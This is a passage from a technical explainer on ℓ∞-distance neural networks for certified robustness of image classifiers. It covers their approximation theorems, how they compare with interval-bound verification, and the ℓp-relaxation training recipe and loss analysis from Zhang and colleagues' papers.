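| negate x₁ | (2, 0) | −2 | max(1.8, 0.7) − 2 = −0.2 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (−2, −2) | −2 | max(2.2, 2.7) − 2 = 0.7 |
| max(−x₁, −x₂) | (2, 2) | −2 | max(1.8, 1.3) − 2 = −0.2 |

The last function is −min(x₁, x₂), so a second neuron that negates it gives the minimum. Small changes to the stored values add a constant to either term.

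### Approximating any 1-Lipschitz function

Zhang and colleagues use these operations to build, for any 1-Lipschitz function g, an ℓ∞-distance net that approximates g as closely as desired on a bounded region. No layer needs more than d + 2 neurons.

The usual proofs for ReLU networks add up many small bumps, but a sum can break the 1-Lipschitz property, so this proof takes a maximum instead. Lay a grid over the region with spacing η. At each grid point z, place an upside-down pyramid-shaped function of height g(z),

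g(z) − ‖x − z‖∞,

whose peak lies on the graph of g and whose sides fall at the steepest allowed rate. Since g cannot fall faster than that, no pyramid rises above it. Every x has a grid point z within η/2. There g(x) is at most η/2 above g(z), while the pyramid at x is at most η/2 below g(z). The highest pyramid at x is therefore within η of g(x).

For example, if g is 0 on [0, 1] and the grid points are 0, 0.5 and 1, the maximum of the three pyramids is a zigzag that equals 0 at the grid points and dips to −0.25 halfway between them. A finer grid makes the dips smaller.

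To compute the maximum in a narrow network, d neurons in each layer copy the input forward. Another neuron builds one pyramid over several layers. The distance ‖x − z‖∞ is the maximum of the 2d terms xⱼ − zⱼ and zⱼ − xⱼ, and the neuron includes one more term in each layer. The last neuron stores the highest pyramid value so far. When one pyramid is complete, the network starts on the next.

The theorem rules out gaps in what the architecture can represent, such as the maximum function in standard Lipschitz networks. But its construction is far too large to guide the choice of network size. A spacing of 0.1 gives 11 grid points per pixel and thus 11⁷⁸⁴ pyramids for an MNIST image, which is more than 10⁸¹⁶. The theorem does not distinguish ℓ∞-distance nets from GroupSort networks, which can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if they are deep enough or their groups are large enough.

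### Boolean functions and order statistics in two layers

ℓ∞-distance nets and MaxMin networks differ in the depth they need. In the 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net can exactly represent any Boolean function, or any order statistic on a bounded region.

On zero-one inputs, one neuron can compute the OR of any selection of inputs and negated inputs. Its bias is −1, and its stored values are −1 for each input selected without negation, 2 for each input selected with negation, and 1/2 for each input to ignore. If any selected input or negated input equals 1, the largest distance between an input and its stored value is 2, so the output is 1. Otherwise the largest distance is 1 and the output is 0.

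Every Boolean function that is true for some input is an OR of ANDs, and each AND is the negation of an OR. The first layer computes these inner ORs, and the second takes the OR of their negations. For example, x₁ XOR x₂ is true when exactly one input is 1:

- h₁ = (NOT x₁) OR x₂ has stored vector (2, −1) and bias −1.
- h₂ = x₁ OR (NOT x₂) has stored vector (−1, 2) and bias −1.
- The output, (NOT h₁) OR (NOT h₂), has stored vector (2, 2) and bias −1.

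For the input (1, 0), h₁ = max(1, 1) − 1 = 0 and h₂ = max(2, 2) − 1 = 1. The output is max(2, 1) − 1 = 1, which is correct. With a threshold of 1/2 between the classes, the network certifies a radius of 1/2 on all four inputs, because its output is 1-Lipschitz. A standard Lipschitz network can certify at most 1/4 on all four.

Two layers can represent any order statistic, because the k-th largest entry is the largest of the minimums over all groups of k entries. Each minimum is the negative of the maximum of the negated entries, so each first-layer neuron can handle one group, and the second layer takes the maximum over the groups.

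However, this two-layer construction needs more than 10²³⁴ first-layer neurons to compute the median of 784 numbers. Similarly, no polynomial-size OR of ANDs even approximates majority. With more layers, an ℓ∞-distance net can compare and swap pairs as a sorting circuit does, and so compute the median with a polynomial number of neurons. Depth therefore matters for ℓ∞-distance nets too, and the two-layer result does not show that a shallow one of practical size can do more than a deep MaxMin network.

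### Certifying a whole training set

A real dataset is in one respect easier to represent than an arbitrary function, because the network only needs to be right near the data. A dataset is r-separated if any two examples from different classes are more than 2r apart in the chosen norm. The distances given at the start yield r = 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, both above the usual perturbation radii.

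In their follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues show that for any r-separated dataset of n examples, a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net with n hidden neurons certifies every example at radius r with the margin test. This net is the nearest-neighbour network from the previous section, but it stores all n examples instead of two. A stored example is at distance 0 from its own class and more than 2r from every other class, so its margin is more than 2r.

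CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so this network's hidden layer would hold about 154 million weights. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained has about 121 million, so the size is not prohibitive. They also give a deeper version with L layers, each with n/L + K + d neurons up to a constant factor, where K is the number of classes.

The trained network falls far short of this. In the first paper, a six-layer ℓ∞-distance net correctly classified only 65.51% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 training images. Training also used shifted and mirrored copies, which are harder to fit than the originals alone, but the gap is so large that the obstacle to fitting this dataset is probably training rather than the architecture.

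The construction memorizes the training set, though, and the theorem covers only stored examples. Suppose a new image is at distance a from the nearest stored image of its own class and, like the training images, more than 2r from every image of another class. Its margin is then more than 2r − a, which guarantees a certificate at ε only if

a ≤ 2(r − ε).

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the right-hand side is about 0.15. Some training image of the same class would have to match the new one to within 0.15 in every pixel and colour channel, which two different photographs rarely do. An image can still pass without satisfying this condition, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

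### A generalization bound that is too loose to use

The first paper does contain a theorem about new images. Zhang and colleagues consider two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a network with a single output g(x) whose sign gives the prediction. Let L be the number of layers, W the width and n the number of training images. With high probability over the choice of training images, for every δ between 0 and 1,

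robust test error at ε ≤ (share of training images with y·g(x) ≤ δ + ε) + about LW²/(δ√n),

plus smaller terms. The last term leaves out logarithms and constants.

Because g is 1-Lipschitz, an image with y·g(x) > ε keeps its class everywhere within ε, so the proof only needs to bound the share of new images below that threshold. A standard theorem bounds this share using the share of training images below a slightly higher threshold and a measure of how flexible the network class is. To estimate the flexibility, Zhang and colleagues replace each ℓ∞-distance neuron with a small ReLU network that computes the same distance, then apply a known bound for ReLU networks.

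For the CIFAR-10 network, L = 6, W = 5,120 and n = 50,000. Even with δ = 1, the last term is about 700,000, and a bound on an error rate is informative only if it is below 1. Reducing the term to 1 would require about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ training images. The constants, one of which is 48, loosen the bound further.

A smaller network would not make the bound useful, because the theorem requires W to be at least the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, W² is then at least 9.4 million, and even a single layer would need about 9 × 10¹³ images. Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as independent of the input dimension, unlike earlier bounds for all Lipschitz functions, which shrink only as n^(−1/d). The dimension does not appear in the formula, but it still affects the bound by setting the minimum width. The evidence that these networks generalize is their measured certified accuracy on test images.

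### What interval bounds cannot prove

ReLU networks also have theoretical limits when IBP is the proof method. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* using three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in a different class from the outer two. Each point has an interval of radius 1 around it, so neighbouring intervals touch. No ReLU network of any shape allows IBP to prove the correct class on every smaller interval strictly inside these three.

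Separating these points is difficult because the function must both increase and decrease. A simple example of such a function is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], IBP bounds each ReLU by [0, 1] and their sum by [0, 2], although |x| never exceeds 1. Shrinking the interval to [−t, t] does not help, because the upper bound is 2t, still twice the true maximum. No other ReLU network for |x| makes IBP exact on every interval either. A single ℓ∞-distance neuron with one input computes |x − w| + b directly.

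In the follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues cite the three-point theorem as evidence of a fundamental advantage for ℓ∞-distance nets, since their own construction certifies every example at radius r. The advantage holds in this limiting case, where the boxes of different classes may nearly touch, but it does not carry over to the radii used in practice. An earlier theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev states that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within any chosen error of the true range on every box. If ε is below r, there are gaps between the boxes of different classes, so some continuous function equals 1 on the boxes of one class and −1 on the others. A ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within 1/2 of that function's true values certifies the whole dataset. With more than two classes, one such function per class is enough. On CIFAR-10 at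 8/255, ε is less than a third of r, so the three-point theorem does not rule out such a network, though it may have to be very large.

With a single hidden layer, IBP fails even when the gaps are wide. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and ask for a certificate of radius α around each. For α up to 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer has IBP certificates for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For α = 0.1, 25 points are already too many. An ℓ∞-distance net with 25 hidden neurons certifies all 25 at every radius below 1.

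This is because a one-layer ReLU network makes each turn by switching on another ReLU that cancels the slope of earlier ones. The earlier ReLUs stay on, and IBP adds up their slopes without the cancellation, so its intervals get wider with every turn. Mirman and colleagues also show that ReLU networks with one hidden layer can classify these points robustly, but IBP cannot prove that these networks are robust. Modern ReLU networks have several hidden layers, so this stronger limit does not apply to them.

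### Stronger verifiers and the maximum of two numbers

Many of the ReLU networks in current comparisons use IBP only during training, and a stronger verifier certifies them afterwards. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* how much a stronger method helps. They studied relaxations, which replace each ReLU with simpler constraints that its true values always satisfy. IBP bounds each ReLU's output between two constants. The triangle relaxation, the tightest that treats each ReLU separately, uses the smallest triangle containing the ReLU's graph between its input bounds.

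For functions of one variable, the tighter relaxation helps. Baader and colleagues study which continuous piecewise-linear functions a ReLU network can represent with exact bounds on every interval. With IBP, this is possible for every monotone function but not for some convex ones, such as |x|. With the triangle relaxation, it is also possible for every convex function. Relaxations that treat several ReLUs jointly can give exact bounds for all continuous piecewise-linear functions of one variable.

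With two variables, the maximum causes trouble again. Take max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square. The input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper side of the triangle is the line (v + 1)/2, where v = x₁ − x₂. This gives the upper bound

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2,

which reaches 3/2 at the corner (1, 1), whereas the true maximum is 1. IBP gives 2. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. In any such network, they find a small box centred on the line x₁ = x₂ in which every ReLU either does not switch or switches exactly on that line. Inside this box, the triangle bounds are no tighter than those of the one-ReLU network above, which are not exact.

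The Lipschitz bound is exact here. The maximum is 0.5 at the centre of the square, and a 1-Lipschitz function can differ from that value by at most 0.5 elsewhere in the square, which gives the true range of [0, 1]. The same holds for any box with equal sides. The bound can still be loose for a whole ℓ∞-distance net because several maxima can interact, as the certificate in the previous section showed.

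The triangle result, like the three-point theorem, concerns exact bounds. The approximation theorem for IBP also holds for the triangle relaxation, so a suitable network can have bounds as close to the true values as desired. The triangle result also does not limit complete verifiers. Baader and colleagues point to methods that treat several ReLUs jointly and to branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases. One split is enough for the maximum. The network equals x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ elsewhere, so both cases give an upper bound of exactly 1. In a large network, however, each further ReLU that needs a split can double the number of cases, so complete verifiers need a time limit.

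## Training with a gradually sharpened distance

An ℓ∞-distance net of practical size could certify every CIFAR-10 training image, but the one that Zhang and colleagues trained classified only about two thirds of them correctly, even without perturbations. Part of the difficulty is that training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and the maximum that gives the network its certificate makes this rate exactly zero for almost all weights. In their first paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained with a smoother distance and gradually sharpened it. They also changed the normalization, the initialization and the weight decay.

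### Why direct training reaches so few weights

Only the coordinate with the largest gap |xᵢ − wᵢ| affects the output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron. The weight of that coordinate has a gradient of 1 or −1, and all the other weights have a gradient of 0. If the gaps are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the second weight gets no gradient, although changing it by slightly more than 0.1 could make its gap the largest. The gradient with respect to the input, which carries the training signal to earlier layers, also has just one nonzero entry.

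The hinge loss used in the first paper depends on two scores per image, the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The gradient from each score reaches only one weight and one neuron in the layer below, and this repeats at each layer down to the pixels. One image can therefore change at most two weights per layer, or 12 in a six-layer network. A pass over 50,000 images reaches at most 600,000 of the 121 million weights, which is 0.5%. Normalization raises this limit slightly because it spreads some of the gradient over the other images in the batch. Zhang and colleagues observed that direct training from a random start updated less than 1% of the parameters in an epoch.

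Many weights would never change, however long training ran. Blusseau (2024), in *Training morphological neural networks with gradient descent*, explains this for morphological networks, whose units compute maxima such as maxᵢ (xᵢ + wᵢ) or the corresponding minima. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and one weight is at least 0, a term whose weight is below −1 can never be the largest, so its weight never changes.

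The same happens in an ℓ∞-distance neuron, which outputs the largest gap |xᵢ − wᵢ|, because each gap is the larger of xᵢ − wᵢ and wᵢ − xᵢ. In a first-layer neuron with 3,072 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the lowest weight is typically about −3.5, so its gap is at least 3.5 for every image with pixels between 0 and 1. A pixel with a weight of −2 has a gap of at most 3, so it can never determine the output. By this estimate, only about 20 of the 3,072 pixels can determine the output, and the other weights get no gradient from any image.

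### The gradient of the ℓp distance

The ℓp distance gives every weight with a nonzero gap some gradient. Write gᵢ = |xᵢ − wᵢ| for the gaps and D = (Σⱼ gⱼ^p)^(1/p) for the distance. By the chain rule,

∂D/∂gᵢ = (1/p) (Σⱼ gⱼ^p)^(1/p − 1) · p gᵢ^(p−1) = (gᵢ / D)^(p−1).

The gradient with respect to wᵢ has this magnitude, and its sign depends on whether wᵢ lies above or below xᵢ. For a neuron with the three gaps from before, the magnitudes are:

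| p | Gap 1 | Gap 0.9 | Gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1000 | 1.00 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 8 the second weight gets almost half as much gradient as the first. At p = 1000 its gradient is too small for 32-bit arithmetic and rounds to zero, so weights share the gradient only when their gaps are nearly equal. For example, gaps of 1 and 0.999 give gradients of 0.73 and 0.27.

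The entries in the first row add up to 1.08, so moving all three inputs by 0.01 in the worst directions changes the output by about 0.0108. This amplification keeps the relaxed network from being 1-Lipschitz.

Raising the gaps to the power p directly can fail in 32-bit arithmetic, where 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ overflows and 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ becomes zero. Dividing all gaps by the largest one first, and multiplying the result by it afterwards, avoids both problems.

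### The schedule and the optimizer

Zhang and colleagues trained in three phases:

| Phase | p | Epochs, CIFAR-10 | Epochs, MNIST | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 2 | rises exponentially from 8 to 1000 | 650 | 300 | falls along a cosine curve |
| 3 | ∞ | 50 | 50 | continues to fall |

On CIFAR-10, p doubles about every 93 epochs in the second phase and takes 340 epochs to reach 100. With a linear rise, it would reach 100 in 60 epochs and spend much less time at the values where many weights still receive a useful gradient. The learning rate is very low by the time p becomes infinite, so the exact ℓ∞ distance is used only for small final adjustments. If the cosine curve ends at zero, the third phase starts at a learning rate of about 0.00025, roughly 1% of the initial rate.

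Training used batches of 512 images, which were randomly shifted and, on CIFAR-10, also randomly mirrored. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 19.7 seconds on one RTX 3090 graphics card, so the 800 epochs took about four and a half hours.

The optimizer was Adam, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It changes the weight by

learning rate × m / (√v + c),

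where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v allows a weight with tiny but consistent gradients to move almost as fast as one with large gradients, provided that c is smaller still. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹, PyTorch's default c = 10⁻⁸ cuts the step to 9% of the learning rate, while c = 10⁻¹⁰ leaves 91%. Zhang and colleagues used c = 10⁻¹⁰, and in their follow-up Zhang and colleagues report almost identical results with 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹².

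They also lowered Adam's β₂ from the default of 0.999 to 0.99. This setting controls how far back the average v reaches, which is roughly the last 1,000 steps, or ten epochs of CIFAR-10, at 0.999 and about one epoch at 0.99. Old gradients are misleading here because the function changes as p rises. In the 2021 schedule, p grows from 100 to about 108 in ten epochs, which cuts the gradient at a gap of 0.9 by more than half. Zhang and colleagues consider 0.999 too large. With β₂ at 0.98 or 0.995, the follow-up network still reached a certified accuracy of 39.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 40.06% at 0.99. The other average, m, used the common setting β₁ = 0.9.

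### Subtracting the mean after each layer

In an ordinary network with random initial weights, the outputs of a linear layer average about zero, but the output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron without a bias is never negative. If the input is zero and the d weights come from a standard normal distribution, the output is the largest of their absolute values, which Zhang and colleagues approximate as √(2 log d). For d = 5,120, this is about 4.1.

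In the next layer, all inputs are close to 4.1. The largest gap is then at the most negative weight, around −4.1, so the output is about 8.2. Each further layer adds roughly the same amount, so after six layers the outputs are near 25.

Large outputs also make the upper layers nearly useless at the start. From the third layer on, all inputs exceed all weights, so every xᵢ − wᵢ is positive and taking its absolute value changes nothing. The neuron simply computes maxᵢ (xᵢ − wᵢ). A stack of such layers can do no more than a single one, because

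maxₖ (maxᵢ (xᵢ + aₖᵢ) + bₖ) = maxᵢ (xᵢ + maxₖ (aₖᵢ + bₖ)),

which is again a maximum of shifted inputs. Fotopoulos and Maragos (2025), in *Training Deep Morphological Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*, use this identity to show that deep networks made only of such maxima collapse into one layer.

The remedy is to subtract each neuron's average output over the current batch. Zhang and colleagues did not also divide by the standard deviation, because that would break the certificate, as explained earlier. The subtraction makes the hidden layers' biases redundant, so they removed those biases. They left the last layer unnormalized.

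### Starting each layer as a copy of its input

Even with the relaxation and the mean subtraction, deeper networks fitted the training images worse than shallower ones. Ordinary deep networks once had the same problem, and residual networks solved it by adding each layer's input to its output. Such shortcuts would invalidate the certificate of an ℓ∞-distance net, but a layer with the right weights can copy its input without one.

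Zhang and colleagues draw all weights from a standard normal distribution, then set the diagonal weights, which connect input j to neuron j, to −10. While the inputs are small, the other gaps rarely exceed 4 or 5, so neuron j outputs |hⱼ + 10| = hⱼ + 10. If hⱼ = 0.3, the output is 10.3, and the mean subtraction removes the 10. This also works at p = 8, where the other 5,119 terms together raise the output by only about 0.007 when the inputs are near zero.

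The method requires as many neurons as inputs, so in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network it applies to the four middle layers. It also depends on the relaxation, because under the exact ℓ∞ distance the diagonal term would be the largest for every image and the other weights in the neuron would get no gradient. At p = 8, a weight with a gap of 1 has a gradient of only about (1/10)⁷ = 10⁻⁷, but Adam's rescaling still allows such weights to move.

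### Matching weight decay to the distance

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero at every step to keep the network's outputs from growing too large. The usual version is based on the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm and shrinks every weight by the same percentage. This suits an ordinary neuron, because the size of w·x is at most ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂. For a distance, the corresponding bound is

‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖∞ + ‖w‖∞,

so the largest weight is the one that matters. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize ‖w‖p² with the current value of p, which changes each weight by

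Δwᵢ = −λ (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖p)^(p−2) wᵢ,

with λ = 0.005. At p = 2 this is ordinary weight decay. As p grows, it acts more and more on the largest weight alone. For the weights −10 and 1 at p = 8, the first shrinks by 10λ and the second by only 0.000001λ. In a newly initialized middle layer, the decay thus acts mainly on the diagonal weights.

Ordinary weight decay also shrinks weights whose terms are far below the maximum. These weights get almost no gradient from the loss to counteract this, so they drift towards zero regardless of the data. This may be why ordinary weight decay harms these networks.

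### How much each measure helped

Zhang and colleagues tested the measures by adding them in turn to the plain network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. All values are in per cent:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three measures below | 28.21 | 8.42 | 7.02 |
| ℓp relaxation | 55.63 | 35.28 | 32.56 |
| Relaxation and identity initialization | 56.15 | 35.96 | 32.71 |
| Both, with ℓp weight decay | 56.80 | 37.46 | 33.30 |
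| Both, with ordinary ℓ2 weight decay | 53.64 | 32.12 | 29.01 |

Without the relaxation, the network did worse than a program that always gives the same answer, which scores 10%. The relaxation accounts for 25.54 of the 26.28 points gained, identity initialization for 0.15 and ℓp weight decay for 0.59. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues repeated training five times with a different loss, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.37 points for the better settings. The gain of 0.15 points could therefore easily be chance, while the gain of 0.59 points is less likely to be. Ordinary weight decay did 3.70 points worse than no decay, a difference much too large to be noise.

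The experiment in the table did not vary the mean subtraction, so how much that step contributes is unknown. Identity initialization helped much more in the hybrid network, which has a conventional head, than in the plain one.

Its effect in plain networks is clearest when they are deep. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with five to ten layers on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on unperturbed images, again in per cent:

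| Layers | Training, random start | Training, identity start | Test, random start | Test, identity start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.01 | 65.93 | 55.76 | 56.56 |
| 6 | 63.46 | 65.51 | 55.85 | 56.80 |
| 7 | 63.82 | 66.58 | 56.77 | 57.06 |
| 8 | 63.46 | 67.11 | 56.72 | 56.64 |
| 9 | 61.57 | 67.52 | 55.94 | 57.01 |
| 10 | 58.72 | 68.84 | 55.04 | 57.18 |

With random initialization, training accuracy falls once the network has more than seven layers. Identity initialization removes this fall and raises the ten-layer network's training accuracy from 58.72% to 68.84%. Its test accuracy rises only from 55.04% to 57.18%, so most of the improvement does not carry over to new images. Even with identity initialization, going from five to ten layers raises test accuracy by just 0.62 points. The reported results do not include certified accuracy, so they do not show whether depth helps robustness.

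### What the follow-up kept

In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues dropped ℓp weight decay to keep the training procedure simple. They also dropped the gradual increase of ε, which the first paper had used only for the hybrid network. They kept the mean subtraction, the identity initialization, the Adam settings and the increase of p from 8 to 1000 and then to infinity. The large improvement in the follow-up came mainly from a new loss function, which the next section explains.

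The schedule grew to 100, 1,150 and 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, and to 25, 375 and 50 on MNIST. The learning rate started at 0.03 and fell along a cosine curve from the first epoch. The extra epochs on CIFAR-10 made little difference. The new recipe reached a certified accuracy of 40.06% at 8/255 with 1,300 epochs and 39.61% with the original 800. The shorter schedule is probably the better choice for someone still tuning a network.

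### Other ways to train networks of maxima

Research on morphological networks has continued to work on the same obstacle, though usually without certificates in mind. Blusseau notes that smoothing the maximum does not seem to solve all the optimization issues in these layers, and recommends placing morphological layers close to the input and not stacking many of them. Step size also matters, because lowering the largest term in a maximum lowers the output only until the second-largest term becomes the largest. Blusseau derives the exact step size at which this happens, which could serve as an upper limit for the learning rate.

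In their 2025 paper, Fotopoulos and Maragos argue that the gradients are uninformative as well as sparse. A network of maxima, minima and negations can approximate (x₁ + x₂)/2 arbitrarily closely, but almost everywhere its gradient with respect to the input is zero or points along a single coordinate, while the true gradient is (1/2, 1/2). The same holds for ℓ∞-distance nets, so earlier layers can get a poor training signal even when the output is nearly right. Fotopoulos and Maragos propose averaging maxima with minima and putting constrained linear steps between the layers. The averages would be compatible with an ℓ∞ certificate, because the average of two 1-Lipschitz functions is 1-Lipschitz, but the linear steps would be compatible only if they never magnified a change in their input.

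Another approach makes use of the gradient's sparsity. In *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks*, Enaieh and Fercoq (2026) measured this sparsity on MNIST in a newly initialized network with an ordinary linear layer followed by a layer of maxima. On average, 4.8% of the gradient entries were nonzero for a single image, compared with 82% for the loss averaged over all images. So different images give nonzero gradients for different weights, at least with only one layer of maxima. They therefore trained on one image at a time, always the one with the highest loss, and updated only the weights with a nonzero gradient.

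For a network with a layer of minima and a layer of maxima, this cut the time per step on MNIST from 18.96 to 3.48 seconds, and to 0.12 seconds when combined with skipping most updates of the input layer. However, it needed 513 GB of memory instead of 10 GB, and the network classified only 88.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.54% for the ℓ∞-distance net from the first paper by Zhang and colleagues.

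Enaieh and Fercoq's results on initialization may be more useful for ℓ∞-distance nets. They started each hidden neuron as a pyramid centred on a randomly chosen training example, much like the pyramids in the approximation proof of the previous section. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, the worst of ten runs with this start ended with a lower loss than the best run with random weights. An ℓ∞-distance net could likewise start as a nearest-neighbour classifier, but success on such a small dataset is weak evidence that this would help with photographs.

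The most direct alternative to the usual gradient comes from Fotopoulos and Maragos (2026), in *Correlational Training of Morphological Neural Networks*. They replace the maximum with the soft maximum

c + τ log Σᵢ pᵢ e^(xᵢ/τ), where pᵢ = e^(wᵢ/τ) and the pᵢ add up to 1.

As the temperature τ goes to zero, the unit's output becomes maxᵢ (xᵢ + wᵢ) + c. Backpropagation gives the desired change in this output for each image in the batch. The offset c accounts for the average desired change. Each weight wᵢ then moves in proportion to the covariance between the desired change and the input xᵢ over the batch.

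Suppose a batch has two images, with desired changes of 1 and −1. Input x₁ is 5 in both images, while x₂ is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. With equal weights and an exact maximum, x₁ determines the output for both images and its two gradients cancel, so ordinary training changes nothing. The covariance with the desired change is 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so the new rule raises w₂ relative to w₁ because x₂ varies in the desired direction, even though x₂ does not yet determine the output.

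The new rule improved results on eight of nine datasets. On MNIST, test accuracy rose from 62.46% to 95.30%, compared with 98.19% for an ordinary network. Some of that gain may come from the learning rate, which was ten times higher for the new rule. On CIFAR-10 the learning rates were equal, and accuracy rose from 63.96% to 70.20%. The CIFAR-10 model was a transformer with only part of it replaced by morphological layers, and the conventional version reached 81.08%. All the image experiments used τ = 1. Training with exact maxima remains an open problem.

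These networks have no ℓ∞ certificate, since they multiply their inputs by learned numbers and the transformer contains many ordinary layers. But the soft maximum has an advantage over the ℓp distance. It is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ at every temperature, because its gradient entries with respect to the inputs are positive and add up to exactly 1. With equal weights and τ = 0.1, its gradients for the gaps 1, 0.9 and 0.5 are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, close to those of the ℓp distance at p = 8. An ℓ∞-distance net smoothed in this way would keep a valid margin certificate throughout training. However, a soft maximum over thousands of inputs behaves much like an average when τ is large, which could shrink the differences between class scores. It is an open question whether this smoothing would train better than the ℓp schedule.

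## Diagnosing and repairing training that stalls

The 2021 recipe made ℓ∞-distance nets trainable, but its CIFAR-10 network certified only 33.30% of the test images at 8/255. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues examined the margins of the training images and found that almost none were as large as the loss required. They traced this to a conflict between the loss and the ℓp relaxation and designed a new loss to avoid it.

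### A threshold that almost no image reached

The first paper used the hinge loss, which for an image x with correct class y is

max(θ − margin(x, y), 0).

The loss falls as the margin grows. Once the margin reaches the threshold θ, the loss is zero and the image no longer affects training. A certificate at radius ε needs a margin above 2ε, so the natural choice for θ is slightly more than 2ε. For a radius of 8/255, that is slightly more than 16/255.

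The 2021 recipe set θ to 80/255, five times the necessary margin. At the end of training, only 1.62% of training images had a margin above θ. Extending training to 4,000 epochs left the share below 2.5%.

Some images could never have reached this threshold, but too few to explain why 98% fell short. If two images of different classes both have a margin of θ, the difference between their two class scores must change by at least 2θ from one image to the other. In a 1-Lipschitz network it can change by at most twice the distance between the images, so they must be at least θ apart. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are about 54/255 apart, but such close pairs are rare.

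When nearly every margin is below θ, the maximum in the formula has no effect, and the average loss is θ minus the average margin. Since θ is a constant, it does not affect the gradient, and training maximizes the average margin whatever the value of ε. Raising one margin from 0.20 to 0.25 lowers the loss as much as raising another from 0.04 to 0.09, although only the second change adds a certified image at 8/255.

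Lowering the threshold made the results worse, though it should have fixed this. With θ at 6ε or below, certified accuracy fell on both the training and test images. Overfitting would have lowered only the test result, so the problem lay in the optimization. Zhang and colleagues found that the best thresholds for the old recipe were also high at other radii, at 32/255 for a radius of 2/255 and 128/255 for a radius of 16/255.

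### How the relaxation inflates the margins

The first paper by Zhang and colleagues noted that a network with a finite p is not 1-Lipschitz, but the paper used the same loss threshold throughout training, as if a given margin always corresponded to the same degree of robustness.

The amplification factor of d^(1/p), mentioned earlier, shows how much the meaning changes. If each of the d inputs to an ℓp neuron moves by at most t, then by the triangle inequality the output changes by at most

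‖x − x′‖p ≤ (d · t^p)^(1/p) = d^(1/p) · t.

The output changes by exactly d^(1/p)·t if all the gaps |xᵢ − wᵢ| are equal and all grow by t. Over L layers with d inputs each, the factors of d^(1/p) multiply to d^(L/p).

In the CIFAR-10 network, the first layer has 3,072 inputs and the other five have 5,120 each, so the bound is 3072^(1/p) × 5120^(5/p). The table shows how the bound falls during the 2021 schedule and what margin would certify a radius of 8/255 at each stage.

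| p | Epoch | Lipschitz bound | Margin needed at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 to 100 | 568 | 36 |
| 16 | 193 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 287 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 440 | 1.66 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 750 | 1.05 | 0.066 |
| ∞ | 751 to 800 | 1 | 0.063 |

The 2021 threshold of 80/255 is about 0.31, so a margin at the threshold guarantees robustness only from about epoch 287. With θ = 16/255, a margin at the threshold would guarantee robustness only when p is infinite. This helps explain why the recipe needed such a high threshold.

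An upper bound can be far above the real rate of change, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the real rate. They set p back to 8 in the finished network without changing the weights, then ran the PGD search described earlier for the largest score movement. On average over the test images, the score moved 123.5 times as far as the pixels, and the largest ratio was 168.4. A change of one brightness level could therefore move a score by about 0.48, which is more than the threshold. The measurement used the weights from the end of training, so the rate may have been different during the first 100 epochs.

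Raising p can shrink a margin even if no weight changes. Suppose a single layer has 5,120 inputs and one neuron per class, and the class with the smaller distance wins. If every input differs from its weight by 0.9 for class A and by 1 for class B, the distances at p = 8 are 2.62 and 2.91, so the margin is 0.29. At p = ∞ the distances are 0.9 and 1, and the margin falls to 0.1.

The prediction can also flip between p = 8 and the final network, where p = ∞. For example, if class A has one gap of 1 and no others, while every gap for class B is 0.5, then at p = 8 B's many small gaps add up to a distance of 1.45, compared with 1 for A, and the network predicts A. At p = ∞, only the largest gap counts, so the distance is 0.5 for B and 1 for A, and the network predicts B.

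Training stalled under the old recipe because the hinge loss stopped increasing an image's margin once it reached the threshold θ. Early in training, this could happen while the image still lay very close to a decision boundary. The margins then shrank as p rose. In a long training run, Zhang and colleagues saw the share of images above θ drop sharply once p began to rise, and it did not recover during the relaxation. By then most weights received almost no gradient, so training could no longer correct the early mistakes.

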